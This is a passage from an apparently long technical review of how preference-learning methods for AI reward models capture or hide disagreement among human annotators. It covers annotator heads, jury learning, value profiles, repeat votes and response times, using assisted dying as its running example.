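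To estimate disagreement, Davani and colleagues multiplied the share of heads predicting yes by the share predicting no, which gives 0 for a unanimous prediction and 0.25 for an even split. This estimate tracked the annotators' actual disagreement better than an ordinary classifier's confidence did. But a model trained to predict disagreement directly, without using annotator identities, did about as well, with a correlation of 0.47. The heads therefore weren't essential for finding disputed posts, but they also predict who is on each side.

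The measure also uses only each head's yes-or-no prediction, so five heads at 51% and five at 49% get the maximum of 0.25, the same as five at 95% and five at 5%. Using the heads' probabilities instead, as in the table above, would distinguish the two cases.

In practice, each head also needs plenty of labels. In a second dataset, about emotions in Reddit comments, 29 of the 82 annotators had fewer than 1,000 training labels, and some had never marked a particular emotion as present. The heads did worse than the majority-label classifier on four of six emotions. With only the 53 busiest annotators, they did better on four of six, although the results overlapped. A dataset with thousands of occasional annotators doesn't have enough labels from each to train a separate head.

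### Embeddings and juries

An annotator embedding is a short list of numbers that the model learns for each person, while the rest of the model is shared. People who vote alike get similar numbers, so the model can use one person's votes to help predict another's. Xu and Jurgens credit this design with scaling to thousands of annotators who each supply few labels. They also report good results from partial pooling, which treats annotators' parameters as draws from a common distribution. Partial pooling pulls the parameters of annotators with few votes towards the average. This usually makes predictions more accurate, but it also makes those annotators look alike, which can hide disagreement between them.

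Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, trained a model to predict each annotator's rating from embeddings of the text, the annotator and the groups the annotator belongs to. They used 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people from a pool of 17,280, all of whom had rated at least 20 comments. On new comments, a pooled model's predictions of individual ratings were off by an average of 0.90 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Adding group data reduced the error to 0.81, and adding individual identities as well reduced it to 0.61. The improvement was largest for people whose ratings the pooled model had predicted worst. The error fell from 1.12 to 0.65 for Black annotators, compared with a fall from 0.83 to 0.62 for Asian annotators.

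A developer then specifies a jury of 12, such as six women and six men. The system draws many juries that fit the description, predicts how each juror would rate a comment and returns the median jury's verdict. When 16 moderators of online communities designed juries, an average of 13.6% of verdicts differed from a standard classifier's. Two annotators disagreed 46% of the time on the comments whose verdicts changed, against 37% on the rest. Developers using this method have to state whose judgement counts, whereas in pooled training that depends on the make-up of the annotator pool.

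Gordon and colleagues measure uncertainty by how often the verdict changes from one sampled jury to another. As with majority labels, this rate depends on how many people vote. If a large pool splits 55 to 45, about 63% of 12-member juries will side with the majority, counting ties as half, compared with about 99.9% of 1,000-member juries. The split within the juries is a better guide to how divided people are.

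### What demographics add to a person's record

Demographic data is appealing because it is available even for people who have never voted. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested its usefulness on 147,297 ratings from 2,614 real annotators. The ratings covered the intimacy, offensiveness, politeness and sentiment of texts, and the safety of conversations with AI. They trained Llama 3 8B with the kind of output layer that reward models use. For some versions, the input was only the text. For others, it also included the annotator's age, gender, race and education, an identifier for the annotator, or both.

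Demographics improved predictions of how annotators seen in training would rate new texts, but annotator identifiers improved them much more. Adding demographics to the identifiers made no substantial difference. Neither kind of information helped predict the ratings of annotators who had not appeared in training.

The contrast suggested that the model was using demographics to identify individuals. To check, the researchers separated annotators with a unique combination of traits from those with a common one. The large gains came from the unique combinations, which work like an identifier, and the common ones gave no consistent gains. The same effect may explain some of the improvement from group data in jury learning, where the model had seven recorded traits for each annotator and was tested on annotators from its training data.

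Identifiers helped most on texts that divided annotators, where predictions made with them came closer to the real spread of ratings than predictions from the text alone. In four of the five tasks, predictions made with identifiers were almost as close on these texts as on texts that annotators agreed about. All the annotators lived in the United States, and none of the tasks asked them to choose between two answers.

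Other results mostly agree. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) added layers for demographic groups to an annotator-level model of toxicity ratings and found no significant improvement. Its title refers to the mistake of inferring an individual's behaviour from a group's. But Orlikowski and colleagues also cite an experiment in which adding demographics improved predictions, while adding annotator identifiers made them worse than using text alone.

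A model can use a few of a new person's past ratings to predict their other ratings, even though it can't use an identifier it never saw in training. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, gave a model some of a person's ratings as text and had it predict the rest, testing only on people left out of training. They also had a language model summarise the ratings in a "value profile", a description of what the person seems to care about. Past ratings were the most informative, and profiles kept over 70% of their useful information. Demographics added little, except in a US opinion survey, where political affiliation was highly predictive.

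These conclusions rest on four large datasets, and in one of them the "annotators" were values and duties instead of people. The only dataset of chatbot preferences had about 8,000 ratings from 1,400 people, and its results were too noisy to conclude much from. The evidence from real annotators is therefore mostly about ratings of texts and survey answers.

Written profiles can represent disagreement over a contested question. For choosing not to get a vaccine, the model gave a 94% chance of "immoral" with a profile that put the collective good first, and a 92% chance of "moral" with one that put individual liberty first. To find divisive items, the researchers took 100 profiles and calculated how often two of them would agree on each item. The calculated rates explained less than 20% of the variation in how often real raters agreed, partly because most items had only about five raters.

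Written profiles reduce the risk of stereotyping people by race or age, but they can misrepresent someone, because several sets of values may fit the same few ratings and the model may pick one arbitrarily. A profile can also expose views a person never chose to share, such as a position on assisted dying inferred from unrelated choices. Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people write or correct their own profiles. This would be hard with an embedding, because people can't read the list of numbers it consists of.

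### Inferring a new user's preferences

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, built a reward model that works for new users without demographic data or a stored identity. An encoder takes several of a user's choices and produces a bell curve of possible values for z, a short list of numbers describing that user's preferences. The rest of the model uses z to score answers. To train the model, developers only need to know which comparisons came from the same person.

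This design separates uncertainty about one user from disagreement among annotators. The width of a user's bell curve reflects the first and should shrink as that user makes more choices, whereas the disagreement shouldn't disappear with more choices per person. To see whether a question is contested, a developer can infer z for many annotators and check how often the preferred answer differs among them.

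The language experiments used simulated users. One always preferred the more helpful of two answers and another the more honest, according to existing scores for each quality. After seeing a few of a user's choices, a version of the new method based on the small model GPT-2 correctly predicted 75% of that user's other choices, while an ordinary reward model and a distributional one each predicted about 50%. With four simulated users, the new method predicted 61% and the others 53%.

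With two users, an ordinary model could hardly have done better than guess, because the researchers had removed the pairs on which the users agreed. Two users who each follow one clean rule are also much easier to tell apart than members of the public. Poddar and colleagues say they created their own data because realistic preference data from diverse users didn't yet exist at scale. When they tested noisy users by reversing a quarter of the choices the method learned from, it kept its advantage.

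Users' scores can also be on very different scales, which makes it hard to train one assistant for all of them. In simulated robot tasks, the researchers replaced each score with the option's average predicted chance of beating the others. In effect, this gives each user a personal Borda count. It makes training easier but limits the weight a strong preference can have, as in the Pell Grant example.

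### Groups and the worst-off group

Modeling groups of annotators is a compromise between one model for everyone and one for each person. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that best fits all their choices. It then retrains each model on its own annotators' data and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. This requires annotator identifiers and a number of groups fixed in advance. A question looks contested if the groups' models score different answers highest, and the sizes of the groups give the split. Unlike functions fitted to pooled vote shares, each group's model is tied to particular people, who can be asked whether it represents them.

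Chakraborty and colleagues first measured what a single reward model does to a minority, using GPT-4 to play annotators from two groups with different preferences:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2 to 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6 to 1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10 to 1 | 72% | 42% |

Once the majority was twice as large as the minority, the model predicted the minority's choices no better than chance. After four rounds, the grouping method had correctly placed all 60 simulated annotators, who were divided evenly between two groups.

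The next step is to train an assistant to maximise the average reward of whichever group is currently worst off. Tests on three pairs of groups compared this assistant with one trained on a single reward model from evenly mixed data, measuring how often each group preferred each assistant's answers to the starting model's. The first assistant's rate was higher in all six groups, by about 1 to 8 percentage points. Each test used only 50 prompts, so any one of these differences could be due to chance.

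Suppose each camp on assisted dying values its own answer at 1 and the other camp's at −1. If only those two answers are available, the worst-off camp does best when the assistant gives each answer half the time. This holds whether the camps split 55 to 45 or 99 to 1, because the rule doesn't depend on their sizes. If a balanced answer worth 0.4 to both camps is also available, the assistant gives that one.

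This reasoning assumes that the two camps' scores are comparable, but choices between answers can't show whether they are. Adding 2 to all of the no-leaning camp's scores changes none of its predicted votes. But that camp now appears to value the yes-leaning answer at 1 and the no-leaning answer at 3, so the yes-leaning camp always looks at least as badly off. The assistant would then give the yes-leaning answer every time, even with the balanced one available. Developers need some other way to identify the worst-off group before they can train for it.

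The number of groups needed seems to depend on the subject. When Sorensen and colleagues sorted people by value profile, two groups kept 51% of the useful information in the US opinion survey and 60% in a set of safety ratings of chatbot conversations. In the survey, the groups largely matched liberals and conservatives, although the method did not use data on anyone's politics. In the safety ratings, the groups reflected how sensitive people were to toxic language and did not match any demographic category. Groups kept much less of the useful information in data on hate speech and moral judgements. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026), which groups annotators by how much they agree with one another, reports that modelling the groups predicted labels better than modelling majority labels or each person separately, and took fewer resources to train.

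A system can contain several reward models without modelling individual annotators. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains four reward "experts" on crowdworkers' judgements of simulated robots and combines them based on the robot's movements. It therefore makes the same prediction for two annotators who disagree about the same pair of movements.

### Writing the context into the input

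Instead of recording who judged, developers can record what the judgement assumed. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, give a reward model the prompt, the answers and a written context. For the question of why the sky is blue, the context might be "Be scientific" or "Explain like I'm five". If c is the true context, ĉ is the system's guess at it, m is a true margin and m̂ is a predicted one, then:

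error in the margin ≤ |m(c) − m̂(c)| + |m̂(c) − m̂(ĉ)|

The first term is the error that would remain if the system were given the correct context, and the second is the effect of inferring the wrong context. If reward models can judge well in a given context, most of the remaining work is identifying the correct context.

To test this, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write over 20,000 examples in pairs, with each preference reversed by a change of context. For a prompt asking for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, one context favours nutritional facts and history, and the other favours the economic impact on the food industry. Without a context, nobody could do better than chance. The second column below is for another benchmark, in which system prompts supply the context.

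| Reward model | Preference reversals | Multifaceted Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, no context | 51.0% | 51.6% |
| Mistral 7B, with context | 86.7% | 67.9% |
| Llama 3 70B, with context | 92.5% | 68.7% |
| Mistral 7B, trained on reversals, with context | 98.5% | 78.7% |

The reversal scores probably overstate how well the method works, since the researchers designed those examples to be easy to judge once the context is known. Pitis and colleagues also found that a model could infer a useful profile of a person from 16 to 32 of their choices, which makes the approach similar to value profiles.

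Written context can capture information that an annotator identifier misses, such as the instruction a worker was following. It can also show why people disagree. A developer can score the same pair under several contexts and see which ones reverse the preference. If the preferred response depends on the reader's age or expertise, the prompt was underspecified and the assistant can ask about it. The question is contested if the preference depends on whether personal choice matters more than protecting frail patients.

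In that second case, adding the context doesn't resolve the disagreement. "Put personal choice first" makes the preference easy to predict because it favors one answer, so the 55-to-45 split over the answers becomes a 55-to-45 split over which context to use. Somebody also has to think of the relevant contexts and collect votes from real people to find out how common each one is.

### When everyone gets the answer they like

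Most of these models can personalise an assistant, which works well for length and level of detail. On a contested question, personalisation can hide the dispute more completely than pooling does. Suppose an assistant correctly infers every user's position on assisted dying, and gives the 55% a yes-leaning answer and the 45% a no-leaning one. Everyone is satisfied, so the ratings look the same as on a question where everyone agrees, and no user has any sign that about half of the others are getting the opposite advice. A pooled assistant that always gave the yes-leaning answer would at least draw complaints from the 45%.

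Personalisation also relies on guesses about users' views. After making a few choices on other subjects, a user might get an answer on assisted dying chosen for people who made similar choices, even if the user has never mentioned the topic. Sorensen and colleagues propose grouping people partly to avoid over-personalisation, but that doesn't help here, because the groups that best predict votes on a contested question are the opposing camps.

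Developers can also use an annotator-level model to decide what not to personalise. If the model predicts firm votes on both sides of a question about values, a developer can have the assistant present both positions to every user and personalise only its style. But the model can predict only the disagreements of people like those in its annotator pool.

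## What anonymous comparisons cannot reveal

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. Anonymous choices between two answers make the vote share identifiable, but they don't make the reasons behind the votes identifiable. Suppose annotators split 50 to 50 over the yes-leaning and no-leaning answers on assisted dying. They might all be choosing on impulse, each equally likely to prefer either answer. Half might firmly prefer one answer and half the other. Or they might all find the answers equally good, or impossible to compare, and pick one only because the form requires it.

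A developer would want to respond differently to each of the three populations, but all three produce the same data, so a larger reward model or more votes of the same kind wouldn't help the developer tell them apart.

### How much a vote leaves open

Saravanan and colleagues work out exactly what anonymous comparisons cannot reveal. In their model, an annotator shown a pair of answers either prefers the first (+1), prefers the second (−1), or has no strict preference (0). The last covers ties, indecision and a refusal to compare. When annotators are forced to choose, those with no strict preference pick either answer with equal probability.

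Let m(z) be annotator z's average reaction and a(z) the chance that z has no strict preference. Three numbers then describe the population:

- μ, the average of m(z), is the overall direction of preference.
- τ, the variance of m(z) between annotators, is the persistent disagreement.
- α, the average of a(z), is the share of reactions with no strict preference.

The first answer's expected vote share is (1 + μ)/2, so unlimited votes determine μ. They leave τ and α free to take any values, from zero up, that satisfy two limits:

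α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

The limits exist because someone who often has no preference can't also have a strong average reaction. For every permitted combination, the researchers construct a population that would produce the same votes. In the 50-to-50 example, μ is 0 for all three populations. Both τ and α are 0 for the impulsive population, τ is 1 for the firm camps, and α is 1 for the people with no preference.

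| Vote | μ | Highest possible α | Highest possible τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 55–45 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 80–20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| 99–1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

A nearly unanimous vote leaves little room for hidden disagreement, but a close vote is compatible with almost any amount of it. If two populations produce the same votes, any test that uses only those votes to tell them apart will be wrong at least half the time for one of them.

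The theorem doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry formula or any other link between scores and choices. It does assume that annotators with no preference choose as if by a fair coin flip, which is a more favorable condition than ordinary data usually provides. Suppose half of the annotators have no preference and always pick the longer answer, while the other half are evenly divided. The longer answer gets 75% of the votes even though neither answer is preferred overall, so the votes don't correctly show even the direction of the overall preference.

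The theorem also allows any pattern of preferences. A method that assumes more about how people choose can learn more from the same votes, if its assumptions are true. The paper's experiments use synthetic votes from populations built to match the proofs, rather than votes from real people, so they check the mathematics but don't show how common each kind of population is.

### Asking the same person twice

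Repeat votes identify persistent disagreement. If we write votes as +1 and −1, two votes differ with probability (1 − their average product)/2. The average product is μ² for two different people, and μ² + τ for one person asked twice, because both votes then reflect the same tendencies. Subtracting one probability from the other gives:

disagreement between people − disagreement within people = τ/2

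Suppose two different annotators disagree about a pair 50% of the time, and an annotator who sees the same pair again changes their answer 10% of the time. The gap between these rates is 0.4, so persistent disagreement is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

That figure still fits more than one population. Annotators could form two equal camps whose members choose their own side about 95% of the time. Or 80% of annotators could never change their answer, with half of them on each side, while the other 20% choose at random. In both cases, most of the split would remain if the annotators voted again.

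Developers can estimate τ by re-asking only a sample of annotators. If they know the vote share well, repeat votes from 100 annotators give a standard error of at most 0.10. That is enough to distinguish firm camps from random choices on one question, but not a τ of 0.1 from 0.2. Averaging over many questions would give a more precise estimate for a whole topic.

### Memory and consistent mistakes

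The calculation assumes that an annotator's two votes are independent apart from the annotator's lasting tendencies. But people who remember their first answer may repeat it to seem consistent. If everyone's first choice was random, and 60% repeat it from memory while the rest choose at random again, 20% of annotators will change their answer. The formula then gives a τ of 0.6, although the true value is 0.

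Annotators who always pick the answer shown first can have the same effect. If everyone does this, and each annotator sees the answers in a random order that stays the same for both votes, two annotators differ half the time and nobody changes their vote, so τ appears to be 1. If the order were swapped for the second vote, everyone would change their vote and the formula would give −1, which is impossible for a variance.

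A longer wait between votes weakens people's memory of the first vote, but it also gives them time to change their minds for good reasons, such as having cared for a dying relative. A τ measured over a week is therefore a different quantity from one measured over a year. Rewording the answers can also hide the repetition, but people without settled attitudes may react to the new wording.

Consistent mistakes are harder to deal with. An annotator who wrongly believes that relatives could consent on a patient's behalf, or who has misread the instructions, might choose the no-leaning answer every time. More repeats would only confirm that the mistake is stable. As Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge, τ includes stable differences of this kind as well as differences in values.

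To find such mistakes, developers could correct the factual error or clarify the instruction, and then measure τ again. Changing only the number of votes would not reveal them. A large drop in τ would mean that much of the disagreement came from the mistake. Any remaining disagreement would be better evidence of a contested question, although it could still include differences in taste.

### What a "no preference" option adds

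Asking annotators the same question again can't distinguish those who choose on impulse from those who have no preference and flip a coin, since both change their answer half the time. Adding a "no preference" option separates them. The share who choose this option gives α, and the first answer's share minus the second's gives μ.

| Population behind a 50–50 vote | People who change their vote when re-asked | People who choose "no preference" |
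|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses on impulse | 50% | 0% |
| Two firm camps | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 100% |

The two columns distinguish all three populations only when read together. Suppose that, on assisted dying, 30% prefer the yes-leaning answer, 20% prefer the no-leaning one and 50% have no preference. Then α is 0.5, but τ could be anything from 0 to 0.49, because the 30% and 20% might be the same people each time or different people.

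The option works only if people use it honestly. If they used it to avoid difficult choices, as Nvidia feared with HelpSteer2, α would be too high. The option also doesn't distinguish people who like both answers from people who think the answers involve values that nobody can weigh against each other. Separating those groups would take more response options. Developers must also train on the ties instead of discarding them. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) extends the Bradley-Terry model to do so.

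Saravanan and colleagues turn the two measurements into a rule, with thresholds that the developer sets:

1. If α is above its threshold, ask for more information or abstain.
2. Otherwise, if τ is above its threshold, personalise.
3. Otherwise, treat the disagreement as noise and average it out.

The simulations set both thresholds at 0.15 and gave each question 512 ordinary votes and up to 64 of each richer kind. Only the combination of repeat votes and a "no preference" option reliably led to the right action. The formal guarantee requires far more votes. It takes about 15,000 repeated pairs of votes, 61,000 ordinary votes and 1,000 votes with the extra option to be 95% sure of the right action on one question whose α and τ are each at least 0.1 from the threshold. This bound is conservative, so a real study would probably need far fewer.

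The rule can also fail to identify a contested question. If 20% of people have no preference and the rest form two equal, firm camps, α is 0.2 and τ is 0.8. The rule would call for more information, even though most people have made up their minds. Where τ is high because people's values differ, presenting both positions may be better than personalising, which can hide the dispute from users.

### Why average utility stays hidden

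Anonymous votes also hide how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank answers by average utility from such votes, even with unlimited comparisons of every pair. In their proof, people always choose the answer they value more, so a vote doesn't show how strongly they prefer it. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, choices are noisy and people who care more choose more consistently, so votes might seem to reveal how much they care.

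Shirali and colleagues show that noise doesn't solve the problem. They take any population, multiply everyone's utilities by a number γ, and add indifferent people until the original population makes up 1/γ of the total. These changes leave every answer's average utility the same. But as γ grows, the indifferent people cast nearly all the votes, and every vote share approaches 50%. This happens whatever the original ranking was, so a method would have to recover different rankings from nearly identical vote shares.

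For example, suppose everyone values the yes-leaning answer 1 unit more than the no-leaning one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, it gets 73% of the votes. If γ is 10, nine-tenths of the new population are indifferent and one-tenth value the answer 10 units more. The average advantage is still 1 unit, but the vote share falls to 55%. Other populations would produce the same 55% with very different averages:

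| Population | Share choosing the yes-leaning answer | Its average advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers it by 0.2 units | 55% | +0.2 |
| 90% are indifferent and 10% prefer it by 10 | 55% | +1.0 |
| Five-eighths prefer it by 2 and three-eighths prefer the other by 10 | 55% | −2.5 |

Pooled training ranks answers by average utility under some special conditions, but the votes on a single pair can't show whether a population meets those conditions.

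### Two labels from one person

Shirali and colleagues also ask how much extra information would help. Their least demanding remedy links each comparison to another by the same person, possibly about a different question. From these linked choices, a model learns how likely one person is to make any two given choices. Applying the model to the same pair twice gives an estimate of how much the utility gap between two answers varies from person to person:

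variance of the gap ≈ variance of people's choice probabilities / (slope of σ at the average gap)²

The method avoids the memory problem because nobody has to answer the same question twice, but it depends on the model generalising correctly from linked choices about different questions.

The researchers use the variance to correct DPO's predicted vote shares, but the correction is only approximate and is least accurate for firm camps. Suppose there are two equal camps with a τ of 0.8. The variance of the choice probabilities is 0.2 and the slope at an average gap of zero is 0.25, so the estimated variance of the gap is 0.2 / 0.25² = 3.2. If everyone follows the Bradley-Terry formula, the true variance is about 8.3. As the camps approach complete firmness, the estimate rises only to 4, while the true variance grows without limit.

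In a toy simulation with three types of user, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise over the options with the highest average reward. The corrected version favoured those options. Corrections stronger than the theoretical one worked even better, perhaps because the approximation understates large differences.

Users' average utility can be recovered exactly with much more information. The method has one representative of each type of user vote on every pair, and assumes they all follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Among unanimous votes, the odds in favour of the first answer are then e raised to the sum of the representatives' utility gaps between the two answers, so the average can be calculated from those odds. In the experiment with simulated tastes in length, training on unanimous votes raised the reward model's agreement with the average reward from 89.6% to 93.9%, and DPO's from 67.4% to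 71.7%.

However, the method discards every pair on which anyone dissents. The researchers prove that, with more than three types of user, any loss that trains the assistant directly must do the same if it is to find the best policy reliably. This is especially wasteful on contested questions. If representatives of two opposed camps each choose their own side 95% of the time, they agree only about 10% of the time, and only when one of them has chosen the other side by mistake. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores would use all the data, but developers would need to know each annotator's type.

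### One choice among three answers

In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) propose showing each person three answers instead of two and asking them to pick the best. This change doesn't require knowing anyone's identity.

In one model of preferences, a person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of an answer, and the weights vary between people. If half the population has one set of weights and the other half has exactly the opposite weights, every two-way vote splits 50-50. A population that cares about none of the features would produce the same split.

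Suppose the only feature is how far an answer leans towards yes: 1 for the yes-leaning answer, 0 for the balanced one and −1 for the no-leaning one. Half of the annotators give this feature a weight of 3 and half give it −3. Using the three-answer version of the Bradley-Terry formula, we get:

| Choice offered | Two opposed camps | Everyone indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| Any two answers | 50–50 | 50–50 |
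| Share choosing the balanced answer from all three | 5% | 33% |

The three-way choice reveals the camps because almost nobody's favourite is in the middle. A theorem from economics, which Chidambaram and colleagues apply to AI training, shows that if an unlimited number of people each make one such choice, their choices identify the whole distribution of weights. The theorem requires that noise follow the assumed formula, that the answers vary enough in every feature, that people's weights be unrelated to which answers they see, and that extreme weights be rare enough. InstructGPT's contractors gave full rankings, which contain more information than a three-way choice.

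The benefit in practice was modest. The researchers simulated people with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, who each made one choice between short phrases. Offering three options instead of two raised the method's accuracy to 58% for both opposed personalities, from 52% for one and 55% for the other. Accuracy for the third fell slightly, from 65% to 63%. Models given everyone's personality reached 76% and 77% for the opposed pair.

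Even in theory, the method identifies only the preferences people have at the moment of choosing. If everyone switched at random between the two opposite sets of weights from day to day, the data would look the same as if there were two lasting camps. A three-way choice therefore can't replace a repeat vote. Many varied two-way choices from each person would identify that person's weights, but the number required grows with the number of features, and a realistic reward model has a very large number of them.

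### Response times

In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) try to recover average utility from how long each choice takes. They use the drift-diffusion model, a standard psychological model of decision-making in which evidence builds up with random fluctuations until it reaches a threshold, b, in favour of one answer or the other. Its average rate of drift, v, equals the difference between the two answers' utilities for the person choosing.

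If we ignore decision time, the chance of choosing the first answer is σ(2bv), which is the Bradley-Terry formula. But stronger preferences also lead to faster decisions. With a threshold b of 1, a choice takes 0.99 units of time on average if the utility gap v is 0.2, and 0.33 units if it is 3. Two camps with strong opposing preferences would therefore answer faster than people with no preference.

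The researchers derive a weight for each response time. They count a vote for the first answer as plus that weight and a vote for the second as minus it. The average of these values equals the average utility gap, whatever the distribution of preferences, even if each anonymous person votes only once. They prove that the threshold can also be estimated from the response times if it is the same for everyone.

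This shared threshold makes one person's utilities comparable with another's, but votes alone can't establish it. It serves a similar purpose to the conventions that fix the scale of bell-curve reward models. If thresholds differ, the estimate settles on the lowest one in the population, so a cautious annotator with strong views can look almost indifferent.

Echenique and colleagues tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. They compared the estimated weights with an average of weights fitted separately to each participant. On a measure where 1 means the two sets of weights point in exactly the same direction, the method scored about 0.998, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for choices alone. The improvement is small because using choices alone was already close, and the target came from fitting the Bradley-Terry model to each person's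 choices.

The formula could give careless annotators too much weight. With a threshold of 1, a vote cast after 0.25 units of time gets a weight of 3.0, while a vote cast after 1 unit gets 0.16. Someone who clicks without reading would therefore count about 19 times as much as someone who thinks it over.

Reading time also makes response times harder to interpret. Someone comparing two long answers may spend minutes reading and only seconds deciding, and people read at different speeds. The researchers can correct for a delay that is the same for everyone, but they leave delays that vary between people for future work. They suggest treating the extra difficulty of long answers as another feature in the model. However, standard preference datasets don't record response times, so the researchers could not test the method on comparisons of AI answers.

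## Narrow annotator pools, AI-made labels and new questions

Soft labels, sets of reward functions and repeat votes can recover a disagreement only if it appears in the annotators' votes. The public may be split on assisted dying while everyone in the annotator pool favours the yes-leaning answer. In that case the votes are unanimous, nobody switches when asked again, and nothing in the data widens a distributional reward model's range.

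### When the pool agrees and the public doesn't

A pool can hide much of a dispute without excluding anyone. Suppose the public splits 55 to 45 in favour of the yes-leaning answer, but people who prefer the no-leaning one are a quarter as likely to sign up for annotation work. The pool then splits 83 to 17. The best-fitting margin rises from 0.20 to 1.59, and three randomly chosen annotators all agree 58% of the time instead of 26%. Collecting more votes from the same pool only gives a more precise estimate of the 83%. Counting every no-leaning vote four times would restore the public's split, but the developer would have to know how readily each group signs up, and each group would need at least some members in the pool.

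Chua and colleagues cite a real question with this structure. In a 2024 survey of young Malaysians, 49% supported ethnic-based privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous groups) and 48% supported equal treatment. But 73% of Malay respondents favoured the privileges, while 65% of respondents from East Malaysia favoured equal treatment. A developer who recruited only young Malays would see a clear majority for the privileges, and one who recruited only in East Malaysia would see a clear majority for equal treatment. Both pools would still show some disagreement, but they would make the country look less divided than it is.

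PRISM, the dataset of chatbot ratings from people in 75 countries, was an attempt to widen the pool. Its 1,500 participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). For some conversations, participants had to pick a subject that reflected their values or would divide their community, and many chose topics such as abortion or the Israel–Palestine conflict.

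The models' ranking depended on who voted. Among participants in the US, Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower than it did overall, and in Africa a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, since even samples of 100 people gave noisy rankings.

The researchers also simulated what would happen if a small panel chose one model for everyone in the US. Panels of 100 men tended to choose models that suited the public less well than those chosen by representative panels of 100 people. Panels of 100 white participants chose slightly better models than representative panels did for the population as a whole, but worse ones for people who weren't white, a loss that the population average hides.

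No model was the favourite of a majority. When the most popular model in the US appeared beside three others, participants chose it at most 45% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. People's favourites differ, although many who chose another model might still have found the most popular one acceptable.

PRISM's participants were also disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all of them spoke English. *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces a newer multi-country dataset, argues that PRISM lacks diversity of values too. Recruiting by country or gender doesn't guarantee that diversity. Xu and Jurgens cite evidence that people's moral values influence what they find offensive more than their geographic or cultural background does. A pool could match the census on every recorded trait and still contain almost nobody who objects to assisted dying on principle.

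*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) summarises a 2023 finding that models trained with RLHF moved towards the opinions of liberal, richer and more educated people, and reflected those of older and religious people less well. The finding concerns the models' answers, so a skewed annotator pool is only one possible cause. But the pattern is worrying for questions like assisted dying, which many people oppose for religious reasons.

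A dispute can also disappear because of the answers annotators see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) points out that language models tend to write similar answers to the same prompt. If both answers on assisted dying lean towards yes, annotators who are evenly divided on the issue can vote only on the wording. The researchers therefore deliberately generated answers that differed, and found that this made people's varied preferences easier to learn. Their dataset, Community Alignment, includes 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators each, and 66% of its comparisons are in languages other than English.

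More data of this kind isn't always better. *PLURAL* reports gains over Community Alignment for India and Brazil with only about 18,000 rows per country, while Community Alignment has 53,988 for India and 32,648 for Brazil. A broad pool of annotators also doesn't help much if the next step discards their disagreements. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people, then varied whose ratings a model learned from and technical choices such as how to combine conflicting ratings. Both affected the model's behaviour.

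### Labels from AI judges

Developers can also use an AI judge to label the pairs. With only one verdict per pair, the labels can't show disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues found that AI judges often pick a winner on pairs that divide annotators.

Disagreements among AI judges reflect differences between models. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tested eight judges on chatbot answers that contain advertising. People could choose either answer or a tie, and the judges' majority vote matched only about half of their verdicts. One small model trained on human preferences did better than all eight judges combined. The paper concludes that adding judges doesn't necessarily add independent measurements of what people prefer.

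*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by trying to predict people's scores from those of a group of LLM judges. The judges' scores left between 55% and nearly all of the variation in people's scores unexplained, depending on the rubric. On one rubric, the median judge's scores were less than half as spread out as people's.

AI judges have consistent preferences of their own. In *DSArena* (2026), three recent models judged 500 comparisons of AI-written data analyses, and each matched people's votes about two-thirds of the time. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another only 73% of the time, so that rate alone doesn't show that the models are poor judges. But the models gave more weight than people did to statistical justification and less to visual clarity, and their rankings of the competing systems only loosely matched people's. A developer who replaced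 human annotators with these models would still be getting labels from a narrow pool.

An AI judge's high agreement with people can also be misleading. If annotators split 70 to 30 on every pair, two of them agree 58% of the time, while a judge that always picks the more popular answer matches a large pool's majority every time. The judge appears to outperform people even though it never represents the other 30%. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) introduced a fairer human baseline for software tasks such as summarising code. Under that baseline, people outperformed the judges overall on all three benchmarks. According to the paper, a mismatched baseline or selection bias can produce the advantage that judges sometimes appeared to have on contested items.

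### Asking a model for the vote share

A developer can ask a model what share of people would prefer an answer, instead of asking which answer is better. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested this with models of 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. The correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was at most 0.23 on HelpSteer2 and reached 0.46 on posts that annotators had checked for hate speech.

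The researchers also singled out items where the less popular label got at least a third of the votes. For HelpSteer2, the best model's predicted vote share was wrong by 18 percentage points on average, while always predicting 50% would have been wrong by at most 17.

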